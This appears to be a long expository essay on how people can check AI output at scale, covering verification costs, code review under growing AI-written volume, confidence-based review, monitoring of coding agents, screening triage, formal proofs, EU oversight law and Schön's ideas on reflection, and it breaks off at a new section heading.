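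Rewording a problem can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the typical model scored about 94%. The typical model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in their original wording, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had failed. These models were weaker than today's best, but the result fits the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found in leading models. A reader could not have predicted from a problem's difficulty which wordings would lead to a wrong answer.

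Errors are still partly predictable, though, which can help a reviewer decide what to check. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Someone who asks a leading model to read figures off a chart therefore has reason to check them against the chart, even if the model's written work has been faultless for weeks.

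## What checking costs when AI produces more than a person can read

Even a reviewer who never gets tired or bored can check only a limited amount of AI output in a day. Suppose a company's AI writes 1,000 replies to customers a day, and a careful check of each takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 50 hours, or a full day's work for about six people. If 2% of the replies are wrong and the reviewers catch half of the errors, they stop ten bad replies a day, one for every five hours of checking, and miss the other ten.

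### When a check is worth making

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to establish whether one output is correct. Checking an output is worthwhile when:

chance of error × chance of catching it × harm avoided > verification cost

In the example, 0.02 × 0.5 × harm has to exceed three minutes, so an error has to do more than five hours' worth of harm. A reply that gives the wrong opening hours probably does less than that, while one that wrongly tells a customer they are insured could do far more.

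The formula leaves out the cost of rejecting good outputs. It also leaves out what reviewers learn about the AI by checking, including its error rate, which a company must estimate to use the formula. If reviewers spend 15 hours checking 300 randomly chosen replies and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of replies contain an error its reviewers would notice. But if reviewers notice only half of all errors, the true rate could be nearly 2%.

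A more accurate AI can make checking less worthwhile. Suppose an error does 20 hours' worth of harm, and a new model makes a tenth as many errors per reply, so the company uses it for ten times as many replies. The expected number of errors stays the same, but a checker must read ten times as many replies, on average, to catch each one and prevent the same 20 hours of harm.

| | Old model | New model |
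|---|---|---|
| Replies a day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong replies | 20 (2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Hours needed to check everything | 50 | 500 |
| Hours of checking per error caught | 5 | 50 |
| Worth checking everything? | Yes | No |
| Errors that reach customers | 10 | 20 |

With the new model, the company would spend 50 hours checking to prevent 20 hours of harm, so it sensibly stops checking. Twice as many errors then reach customers, which doubles the total harm even though the AI is ten times as accurate. The average time lost to checking and errors together still falls from 15 minutes per reply to 2.4, so the change may be a good one overall. If reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, checking is even less worthwhile than the table shows.

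The company may not bear all of the harm, either. If the customer loses 19 hours to a wrong reply and the company loses one, a company that counts only its own losses won't check even the old model's replies.

### Growing review loads in software

Some of the best records of this problem come from programmers, who usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request" for a colleague to review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

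The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Applying those shares to the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment also grew, by about two thirds, so people were doing more of this fuller kind of review even though it covered a smaller part of the code.

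The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, although the company should have had to undo more changes if the missing reviews would have caught many serious errors. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They caution that such measures don't capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain. The company may have dropped checks that weren't worth the effort, or it may be accumulating problems it hasn't noticed yet.

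Reviewers elsewhere report more strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since their colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable responses, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to answer.

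Each check can also take more work. One developer said they used to review code less rigorously if its author usually wrote code that worked, but now had to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it. Reviewers could once use a colleague's record to estimate the chance of error, but that record is less useful when they can't tell how much of the code the colleague wrote or even read. Almost half of respondents (49%) said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. AI seems to have helped with written descriptions, though, since far more respondents said missing context had become less common than said the opposite.

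Using AI to review the code hasn't clearly made it easier to keep up. In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and most of them thought it made their reviews better and faster. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than respondents who hadn't used it. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload leads people to adopt AI review, rather than AI review making the workload worse.

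The person who saves time by generating code is often not the one who has to check it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about this imbalance. They use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining, testing and taking of responsibility that an author skips and leaves to the reviewer. Respondents were willing to review AI-written code if the change was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and had a person behind it who would answer questions.

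One remedy is to make authors check their own work before they submit it. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey chose this as one of the two most helpful organisational or workflow changes more often than they chose any other. An author who knows what a change is for can usually check it with less effort than a stranger. This advantage disappears if the author asked an agent for the change and never understood the result.

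### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A company that can't check everything can focus its review on the cases where its AI is least confident. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much human review this would take for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the systems had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's records, reached a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician.

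The reliability of this arrangement, R, is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of the remaining cases that the clinicians get right. Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. They counted a system as meeting a target only if a cautious estimate of R that allowed for chance was high enough.

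Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, but needed different amounts of review to meet a target of 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of verdicts accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Estimated reliability if reviewers are right 70% of the time | 75.0% | 79.7% |

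The third and last rows are calculated from the formula and the published results. In 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, a difference a company would miss if it compared only their accuracy scores. GPT-5.4's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts were right (an AUC of 0.60, against 0.68 for Sonnet 5), so reviewers would have to check more of its verdicts to remove enough of the errors.

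The weak point is h, the reviewers' accuracy. No clinician reviewed the cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. That may be optimistic, because cases that make an AI unsure are often hard for people too, as Zhang and colleagues found with census data. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that GPT-5.4 would miss the target if reviewers got fewer than about 80% of their cases right.

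The size of the gap also depends on which confidence levels a system reports. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without human review, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether an answer was correct. Yet people had to review 61.9% of cases with Qwen and only 33.9% with MiniMax, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required.

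A target of 76% is also modest for medical work. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. Selective review saves a lot of work when some errors are tolerable, but very little when the required reliability is close to the reviewers' own.

### Checking more when more is at stake

Chatbot users seem to put more effort into consequential work, as they should under the checking formula. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. An AI model sorted the tasks into four levels by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. The model also labelled how each user mainly treated Claude's output.

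Users accepted the output as it was in 21% of conversations at the lowest level and 13% at the highest. The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. The share in which users substantially reworked the output rose from 46% at the lowest level to 49% and then 60%, but fell to 52% at the highest, which included work such as contracts and regulatory filings. At that level, users' main response was to ask Claude to explain its output or give more detail in 21% of conversations, compared with 11% at the level below.

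Shao and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny before people rely on an answer. People may instead know too little about contract law to rewrite a clause, so they can only ask about it. Asking may help them understand the clause, but the explanation comes from the same system that may have made a mistake in it. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

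People can also rework AI output without checking it. Someone can rewrite every sentence of a business plan and leave a wrong sales figure in place. And a user who copies a contract unchanged may send it to a lawyer afterward, which the conversation wouldn't show. The study is good evidence that people treat AI output differently when the stakes are high, but it can't show whether they catch more errors.

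### Watching an agent instead of approving each step

A person supervising an AI agent can let it work and step in if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people move towards this approach as they gain experience with Claude Code. Newer users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

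Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the AI but have moved from approving its actions to monitoring them. It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The study of paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, supports the point about approvals but doesn't show that monitoring works better.

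The interruptions don't show how well users check Claude's work either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because someone who no longer approves each action has no other way to object. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities, but it also sells the agent and benefits if customers are comfortable leaving it to work.

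Someone supervising an AI agent saves time only if they can look away while it works. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A supervisor who checks only at the end of a run that long may find that the agent went wrong much earlier.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically took another 67% of the run to become visible. In 72% of the runs, evidence such as a search result or a message from another agent contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

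This suggests that spending a few minutes checking an agent's plan and early steps could be more useful than spending the same time on its final report. However, Wang and colleagues looked almost entirely at failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many apparent contradictions, in which case a supervisor who investigated each one would waste a lot of time.

Monitoring is also no use if the harm is done before anyone can react. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, make up only 0.8% of those agents take through its programming interface. If software could identify them reliably, a person could approve those 8 in every 1,000 beforehand and monitor the rest, and would probably give each request more attention than if all 1,000 needed approval. But the estimate comes from Claude's own classification of the actions, often made with little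 information about what happened afterwards.

### Triage

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that people can check less without missing more. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI-supported system and 52,872 to standard reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

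Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection didn't come from radiologists just flagging women more readily. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of the same trial found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

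The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, including some that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The result showed that the AI-supported system was not meaningfully worse, but did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

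The trial was randomised and followed what happened to the women, so it is better evidence than most studies of AI oversight. It counts against the claim that vigilance always scales poorly. But the AI also helped radiologists detect cancers, so triage alone can't explain Gommers and colleagues' results, and at least one radiologist still read each mammogram.

Screening also differs from coding in how AI affects the amount of reading. The number of mammograms depends on how many women attend, so AI that saves reading time reduces the total workload, whereas a coding agent that saves writing time creates more code to read.

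Meta has gone further than the Swedish trial by letting some code go into use without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system that estimates how likely each change is to cause a serious incident, has an AI review the code, and runs automatic tests. By the time they wrote, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use.

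The benefit of such triage depends on how well it separates risky changes from safe ones. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so a check may be worth making only on the flagged ones. But a company that did this would still let through 40% of the harmful changes.

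Changes that went through Meta's system were a third as likely to be reversed as other changes, and a fiftieth as likely to cause an incident. But the system had selected changes that seemed low-risk, so those figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues could have tested whether people would have caught more by sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers. Regular random checks would also help people notice when any triage system's labels stop being right, since otherwise nobody looks at the cases it labels safe.

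Teams can also triage by predicting how much work each review will take. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. Using clues such as the size of the change and the types of file involved, a simple model picked out 20% of the pull requests, which included 69% of those needing the most effort. This helps a team plan its time or turn away submissions that would take a lot of work to review, but a review that takes more work isn't necessarily more valuable, since a one-line change can be quick to review and still shut down a website.

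### Letting software check the work

Software can check some kinds of output so easily that it makes sense to check every one. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each logical step. If Lean's checker accepts a proof, a mathematician doesn't have to read its 50,000 lines to know that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. They still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which might take up two pages however long the proof is.

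The person still has to judge whether the computer proved the right statement. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort invoices by date and a proof that the result is always in date order. A program that deletes every invoice would satisfy the same statement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement also has to require that the sorted list contains exactly the original invoices.

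Definitions can cause subtler problems. In Lean, the natural numbers start at zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Someone who used them for bank balances could easily prove that no account is ever overdrawn. The proof would be correct, but it would not show whether the bank's software prevents overdrafts, because the definition rules out negative balances.

These are silent errors, like the faults in code that passed the automatic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. With a formal proof, a person has far less to read to find them. But many outputs have no precise statement to prove. A company can prove that its payroll program never pays anyone twice, but not that a letter rejecting a job applicant is fair.

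### Laws that require human oversight

A company deciding whether to check AI output may ignore harm to other people, which is one reason for the law to require oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. These rules were due to start to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

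Article 14 is more flexible than the rules Anthropic warns against. It lets oversight vary with the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so monitoring, triage and mechanical checks can all be part of lawful oversight. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses can be exempt from this requirement.

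In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and shifts the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it.

In the customer-service example, if the company gave all 1,000 replies to one reviewer, that person would have less than 30 seconds per reply for a check that takes three minutes. Even with good training and full authority to reject any reply, the reviewer might miss most errors. The company could still say it had a human reviewer, and the reviewer would be easy to blame.

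Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Article 14 already requires oversight to be "effective", which arguably rules out a reviewer with no time to review, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Regulators could make the requirement more concrete by asking companies to plant known errors among real cases and report how many their reviewers find in their usual review time.

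## Reflection after the work and reflection during it

A reviewer with 1,000 AI replies to check sees each one only after its content is settled. Andersson and Elmqvist would object to this even if the reviewer had plenty of time. They base this objection on the work of Donald Schön, who studied how architects, psychiatrists, social workers and other professionals think as they work. On their reading, people who calibrate their trust mostly reflect on finished output, when they could be reflecting while the work takes shape.

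### Schön's two kinds of reflection

Skilled people do much of their work without thinking about how they do it. A practised accountant can pick out the important facts in a complicated balance sheet within minutes, yet may be unable to explain how. Schön (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, a chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, calls this knowing-in-action. When something surprising happens, people may start to think about what they are doing while still doing it, and change what they do next. This is reflection-in-action. Jazz musicians do it when one player takes a tune somewhere unexpected and the others adjust without stopping. Reflection-on-action happens afterwards, when people think back over a project, which Schön compares to a postmortem.

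*Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996) discusses an architect who sketches a building into the contours of a site. She sees from the drawing that the slope works against the shape of the building, which she hadn't expected. She decides that the site needs a geometry of its own, draws one over the contours and carries on. Schön calls this a conversation with the materials of the situation. Each move has effects the designer didn't intend, and she responds to them with her next move.

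A single project can involve both kinds of reflection. *Professional Contexts for Reflection-in-Action*, another part of Schön's book, describes a studio in which twenty students each spend a semester designing an elementary school. They can rethink their designs as they sketch and build models, and at the end they look back on the result with their teacher in a session called a "crit".

### Whether a check comes too late

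Andersson and Elmqvist's argument has three steps:

1. To calibrate their trust, a person pauses, evaluates an AI's output and decides whether to accept it.
2. Pausing to evaluate is reflection-on-action.
3. An interface that demands reflection-on-action may be putting human effort in the wrong place.

In most experiments on AI advice, people judge the output after they receive it, but people who use a chatbot for real work also make judgements before and during the exchange. Schulz and Speck (2026), in *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, interviewed three experts and held a focus group with four more. They describe a cycle in which people decide whether a task suits AI, question and steer the output as it arrives, and later work out what to do differently next time. The study shows that calibrating trust can involve more than judging the finished output, but with so few participants, all of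 them experts, it can't establish how common this is.

The second step depends on when an action ends. Schön's 1983 chapter defines the "action-present" as the period in which action can still make a difference to the situation. It may last seconds for a lawyer arguing in court, or months for the same lawyer in a long antitrust case. By this definition, a manager who reads an AI's draft contract before signing it is reflecting in action, because she can still change the deal.

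Schön did not stick to this definition. In the 1996 interview he called a designer's pause partway through a project reflection-on-action, even though she might then redefine the whole problem. By that usage, the manager would again be reflecting on action. It also matters whose action we mean, since the AI has finished writing but the manager is still negotiating.

Other scholars have doubted the distinction for different reasons. Michael Eraut, one of Schön's main critics, argued in the 1990s that people can do little reflecting when time is short. Yanow and Tsoukas (2009), in *What is reflection in action*, cite Eraut and point to studies of managers, who switch problems every few minutes, and of firefighters and military officers, who may have to act in a split second. *There's No Such Thing As Reflection*, a sceptical review, contrasts Eraut with the many academics who welcomed Schön's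 ideas. A related complaint is that "reflection" covers too much, from a musician's feel for a tune to the reframing of a whole problem.

Eraut's point about time applies to anyone supervising a fast AI agent. If the agent takes ten actions a minute, its supervisor is present during the work but has little time to think about any one action. Software that pauses the agent would give the supervisor time to think, though Andersson and Elmqvist might classify thinking during the pause as reflection-on-action.

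The label is therefore a weak argument for involving people early. A stronger one is that changes are easier then. If an AI has misunderstood what kind of contract the manager wants, she can correct an outline with one sentence. Once it has written forty pages, she has to start again or patch a document built on the wrong idea. Wang and colleagues' finding that failed agent runs usually go wrong early also supports involving people at that stage.

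Thinking during the work also has a weakness, because it usually starts with a surprise. Schön observed that people tend not to think about an action that brings only the expected results. A silent error causes no surprise, whether people are watching the AI work or reading its output. Schön also warned that as work becomes repetitive, practitioners can stop noticing whatever doesn't fit their habits. Something similar happens to people who check a reliable AI all day, and involving them earlier wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

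A tool can make surprises more likely, though. Schön and Bennett describe Growltiger, a program that let engineering students at MIT draw a bridge, put a load on it and see how it bent. The result often astonished students, and they tried to work out why it had happened. Another program, McCavity, was an automatic tutor that diagnosed their weaknesses and corrected their mistakes. It bored them, and they found ways to get their homework answers from it. Growltiger gave students something to compare with their expectations, as a good test case does for a programmer who suspects a bug.

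### What debriefs show about looking back

A large body of evidence from outside AI counts against the third step of the argument, that reflection-on-action may be misplaced effort. Soldiers, pilots and medical teams often hold a debrief, or after-action review, to discuss what happened in an exercise or real event and what to do differently. In their 2013 meta-analysis, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes.

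Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match a change in rank, not a 25% higher score. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person or team that debriefed did better than about 75% of those that didn't, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. Without the three most extreme results, the average effect falls to 0.54 standard deviations, which means the average person or team that debriefed did better than about 71% of those that didn't.

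Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a reflection as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed particular events, and aimed to learn rather than to judge anyone. Participants also needed more than one source of information, such as several teammates' accounts, an observer or a video. The analysis excluded people who reflected alone or kept a diary.

Someone who approves an AI's answer often has only the answer and their own opinion of it. If a customer acts on a wrong reply and never complains, the reviewer who approved it doesn't find out it was wrong. So looking back at AI output may teach people little because they lack feedback, rather than because they do it after the work. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent errors after they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, which fits this explanation.

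A newer meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's (2021) *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, adds some support. It combined 61 studies and found an average gain of 0.79 standard deviations. Reviews consistently worked better when people could consult an objective record of what they had done. People who ran their own reviews did particularly well with such a record, so an outside expert may not be essential. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no difference between debriefs with and without aids such as video, but only six of their samples clearly lacked them.

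One of Schön's examples works like a debrief. Teachers watched a video of two boys with a screen between them. One boy had a pattern of coloured blocks and had to tell the other how to copy it. When the copy went wrong, the teachers concluded that the second boy couldn't follow directions. A researcher then pointed out that the first boy had asked for a green square, although all the squares were orange. The teachers watched again and saw that the second boy had been making sensible guesses since that instruction. With a recording and another observer, they found a mistake they had missed the first time.

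Still, the debriefing research doesn't prove that feedback makes the difference. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli couldn't compare debriefs with and without several sources of information, because every debrief in their analysis had them. Many of the studies did not assign participants at random, and 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. The studies also measured how well people performed, whereas reviewers of AI output have to find faults in work they didn't produce. The research is good evidence that reflection after the fact can be worth the effort, but much weaker evidence about whether a reviewer will spot the error in the next contract.

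### Shaping a system instead of judging its answers

Andersson and Elmqvist want people to spend their effort on the conditions that produce an output. They divide this work into four activities (Shape, Observe, Stir and Select) and built the writing tool Loom to illustrate them.

An author using Loom starts by giving each character a personality, goals, flaws and secrets. A separate language-model agent plays each character, and the author watches the characters talk to one another. Each character's memory holds the last five messages, plus any older ones that a model rates as emotionally important enough to keep.

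Language models tend to agree with each other and resolve conflicts early, which makes the fiction dull. When that happens, the author can disrupt the scene by typing an event, such as a power cut or a letter falling out of someone's coat. Loom keeps the versions of a scene on a branching timeline, so the author can compare them side by side and choose one to develop.

The author doesn't have to check whether any of this is correct, but still has to evaluate it. Selecting a branch means looking back at passages the AI has written and deciding which is better. Andersson and Elmqvist accept that their method uses both of Schön's kinds of reflection. They write that it differs in having people reflect on the conditions for interesting writing instead of the correctness of an output.

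This concession greatly weakens their complaint about timing. They suggest that designers ask which kind of reflection an interface requires, and suspect a problem if it is reflection-on-action. Loom would look suspect by that test whenever an author steps back to rethink a character. Their objection is more convincing when it is about what writers reflect on rather than when they do it. A novelist who spends the day judging whether each AI paragraph is acceptable may never consider what the book should be about.

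Some designers build tools to support both kinds of reflection. *ChatGraPhT* (Kimm and Tan, 2025) presents a chat interface that displays a conversation as a map, which users can branch, merge and edit. One AI assistant helps with the current exchange, while another reviews the whole map for patterns and missed opportunities. Kimm and Tan tried it only on themselves and found that it deepened their reflection.

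Andersson and Elmqvist, who report no user study of Loom, suggest that future studies follow authors over time and ask them to think aloud. They also propose measuring "felt understanding", a person's sense that working on a problem gave them a deeper grasp of it. Relying on that measure would be risky, because programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were nearly as confident when they missed a silent error as when they fixed one. A feeling of understanding could mislead people in the same way.

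### Taking part while an agent works

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested a way of involving people in work that does have right answers. Their system, PISTA, is an AI agent inside Microsoft Excel. Before it starts, it shows the user its plan and a list of decisions they may want to change, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

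At each pause, the user sees what the agent did, why, and the formula it used. If one formula fills 500 cells, they can check the formula instead of 500 numbers. They can also ask questions, correct that step alone, or try a different approach on a branch without losing the original. Sabouri and colleagues added branches after an earlier trial in which five of eight people hesitated to edit a step because they couldn't tell how the edit would affect later steps.

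Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with PISTA and another with an ordinary version of the agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five parts, such as calculating prices from a separate sheet or removing duplicate entries.

| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
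| Average length of a prompt, in words | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points in explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The clearest benefit was that participants better understood what the agent had done. After each task, they explained its actions and the reasons for them, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned details such as steps, reasons, formulas or errors. Participants mentioned about 50% more of these details after using PISTA, a statistically significant difference. Such understanding matters to anyone who has to maintain the spreadsheet or defend its figures to a colleague.

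But participants got only three percentage points more of the work right, which is less than a sixth of one part per session. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a later review, and several participants said so in interviews. The count of problems found is weaker support, because it includes problems the software pointed out and the researchers don't report the difference as statistically significant.

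PISTA also showed users formulas, explanations and suggested questions that the ordinary agent didn't provide, so the two differed in more than timing. To test whether taking part during the work matters in itself, researchers could give another group the same information after the agent had finished. If that group understood the spreadsheet as well as PISTA's users did, the information would explain the benefit.

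Several participants said they trusted PISTA more, which Sabouri and colleagues take as a sign that participation can produce calibrated trust. But participants completed about half of the work with either version, so they had little reason to trust PISTA more based on its results. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it. That could be sensible for someone who has already examined each step, but it could also be the start of complacency. The sessions lasted only an hour, which is too short to show whether people would eventually click through PISTA's pauses as Anthropic's testers clicked through permission requests.

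### Asking AI to respond to a person's own reasoning

AI can also join in when a person has a plan but hasn't acted on it. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) share some of Andersson and Elmqvist's dissatisfaction with trust calibration, arguing that research on it concentrates on outcomes and often neglects how people reach their decisions.

They built two AI assistants for choosing investment funds. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell when the user pressed a button. ExtendAI asked users to write down what they planned to do and why, then added comments to their text. For example, one participant planned to buy only one of two biotech funds, and ExtendAI suggested considering both because they had different focuses.

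The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors in such funds, built a portfolio for an imaginary risk-averse 40-year-old. They revised it twice, once with each assistant.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken, in minutes | 17.5 | 8.6 |
| Average increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
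| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

This study is weak evidence that AI which extends people's own reasoning leads to better outcomes, though Andersson and Elmqvist cite it for that claim. Participants spread their portfolios across slightly more countries with ExtendAI, but the difference was tiny compared with the variation between participants, and they did slightly better at spreading money across industries with RecommendAI. Reicherts and colleagues described their study as exploratory and did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

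With RecommendAI, twice as many people were confident in their decision as were satisfied once they saw the outcome. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that this may reflect overreliance. But the researchers had invented the future fund prices, so a disappointing outcome didn't necessarily mean that someone had made a bad decision.

Some participants found ExtendAI's comments easier to check because the comments were about a plan they already understood. One said that every point in RecommendAI's suggestions needed checking, whereas ExtendAI's comments needed only a "small check". This also helps people who calibrate their trust, because they can verify the output with less effort.

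ExtendAI could also reinforce a bad plan. One participant admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and another worried that the AI's agreement would make them overconfident. People who had put a lot of thought into a plan tended to hold on to it and gained little from the comments. Some RecommendAI users, by contrast, followed its suggestions before thinking for themselves. The timing of AI advice therefore seems to matter, and the best moment may be when someone has begun to form a view but can still change it.

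### Why some tasks still need a verdict

Loom suits work such as fiction, where an author wants to explore possibilities and can choose among many good results. ExtendAI suits decisions that depend on a person's own aims and are important enough to justify taking twice as long. PISTA is better for long jobs with steps a person can follow, especially if they have to answer for the result.

None of these methods can establish that a particular answer is right. Someone with a suspicious mole might explore several explanations with an AI, write out their own reasoning and follow every step of the AI's analysis, but they would still have to decide whether to believe its conclusion. A PISTA user may understand every formula in a revenue forecast and still approve a wrong total.

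A person who takes part in each step of a task makes several small judgments instead of one large one at the end. Suppose an agent's job has ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. Left alone, the agent succeeds about 60% of the time. A person who catches and fixes half of the errors as they happen raises this to 78%. Someone who waits until the end, and catches and fully repairs half of the spoiled results, raises it to 80%. Judging early doesn't improve accuracy here, though it may make repairs easier. If the steps are easier to judge than the finished result, so that the person catches and fixes 80% of the errors as they happen, the success rate rises to 90%.

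Participation also takes a lot of time. A company that can't read all of its AI's 1,000 daily replies to customers can't have someone help write each one. It could follow Andersson and Elmqvist's advice and work on the conditions instead, by improving the AI's instructions and the documents it draws on. One better instruction might prevent hundreds of errors, but someone would still need to read a sample of the replies and judge whether they were right to find out if it had.

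## Whether skill at judging carries over to new tasks and new models

Someone who reads a sample of an AI's replies every week learns its habits. An accountant might find that her firm's assistant adds columns reliably but invents tax rules. Applying what was learned in one setting to another is called transfer, and Andersson and Elmqvist claim that vigilance produces little of it.

The accountant's knowledge could become insufficient in two ways. Her firm might ask her to draft employment contracts with the same assistant. She would know the assistant but might not know enough employment law to spot its mistakes. Or the firm might replace the model behind the assistant while her work stays the same. She would still know tax law, but the new model might make mistakes in different places.

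### What it takes to learn good judgement

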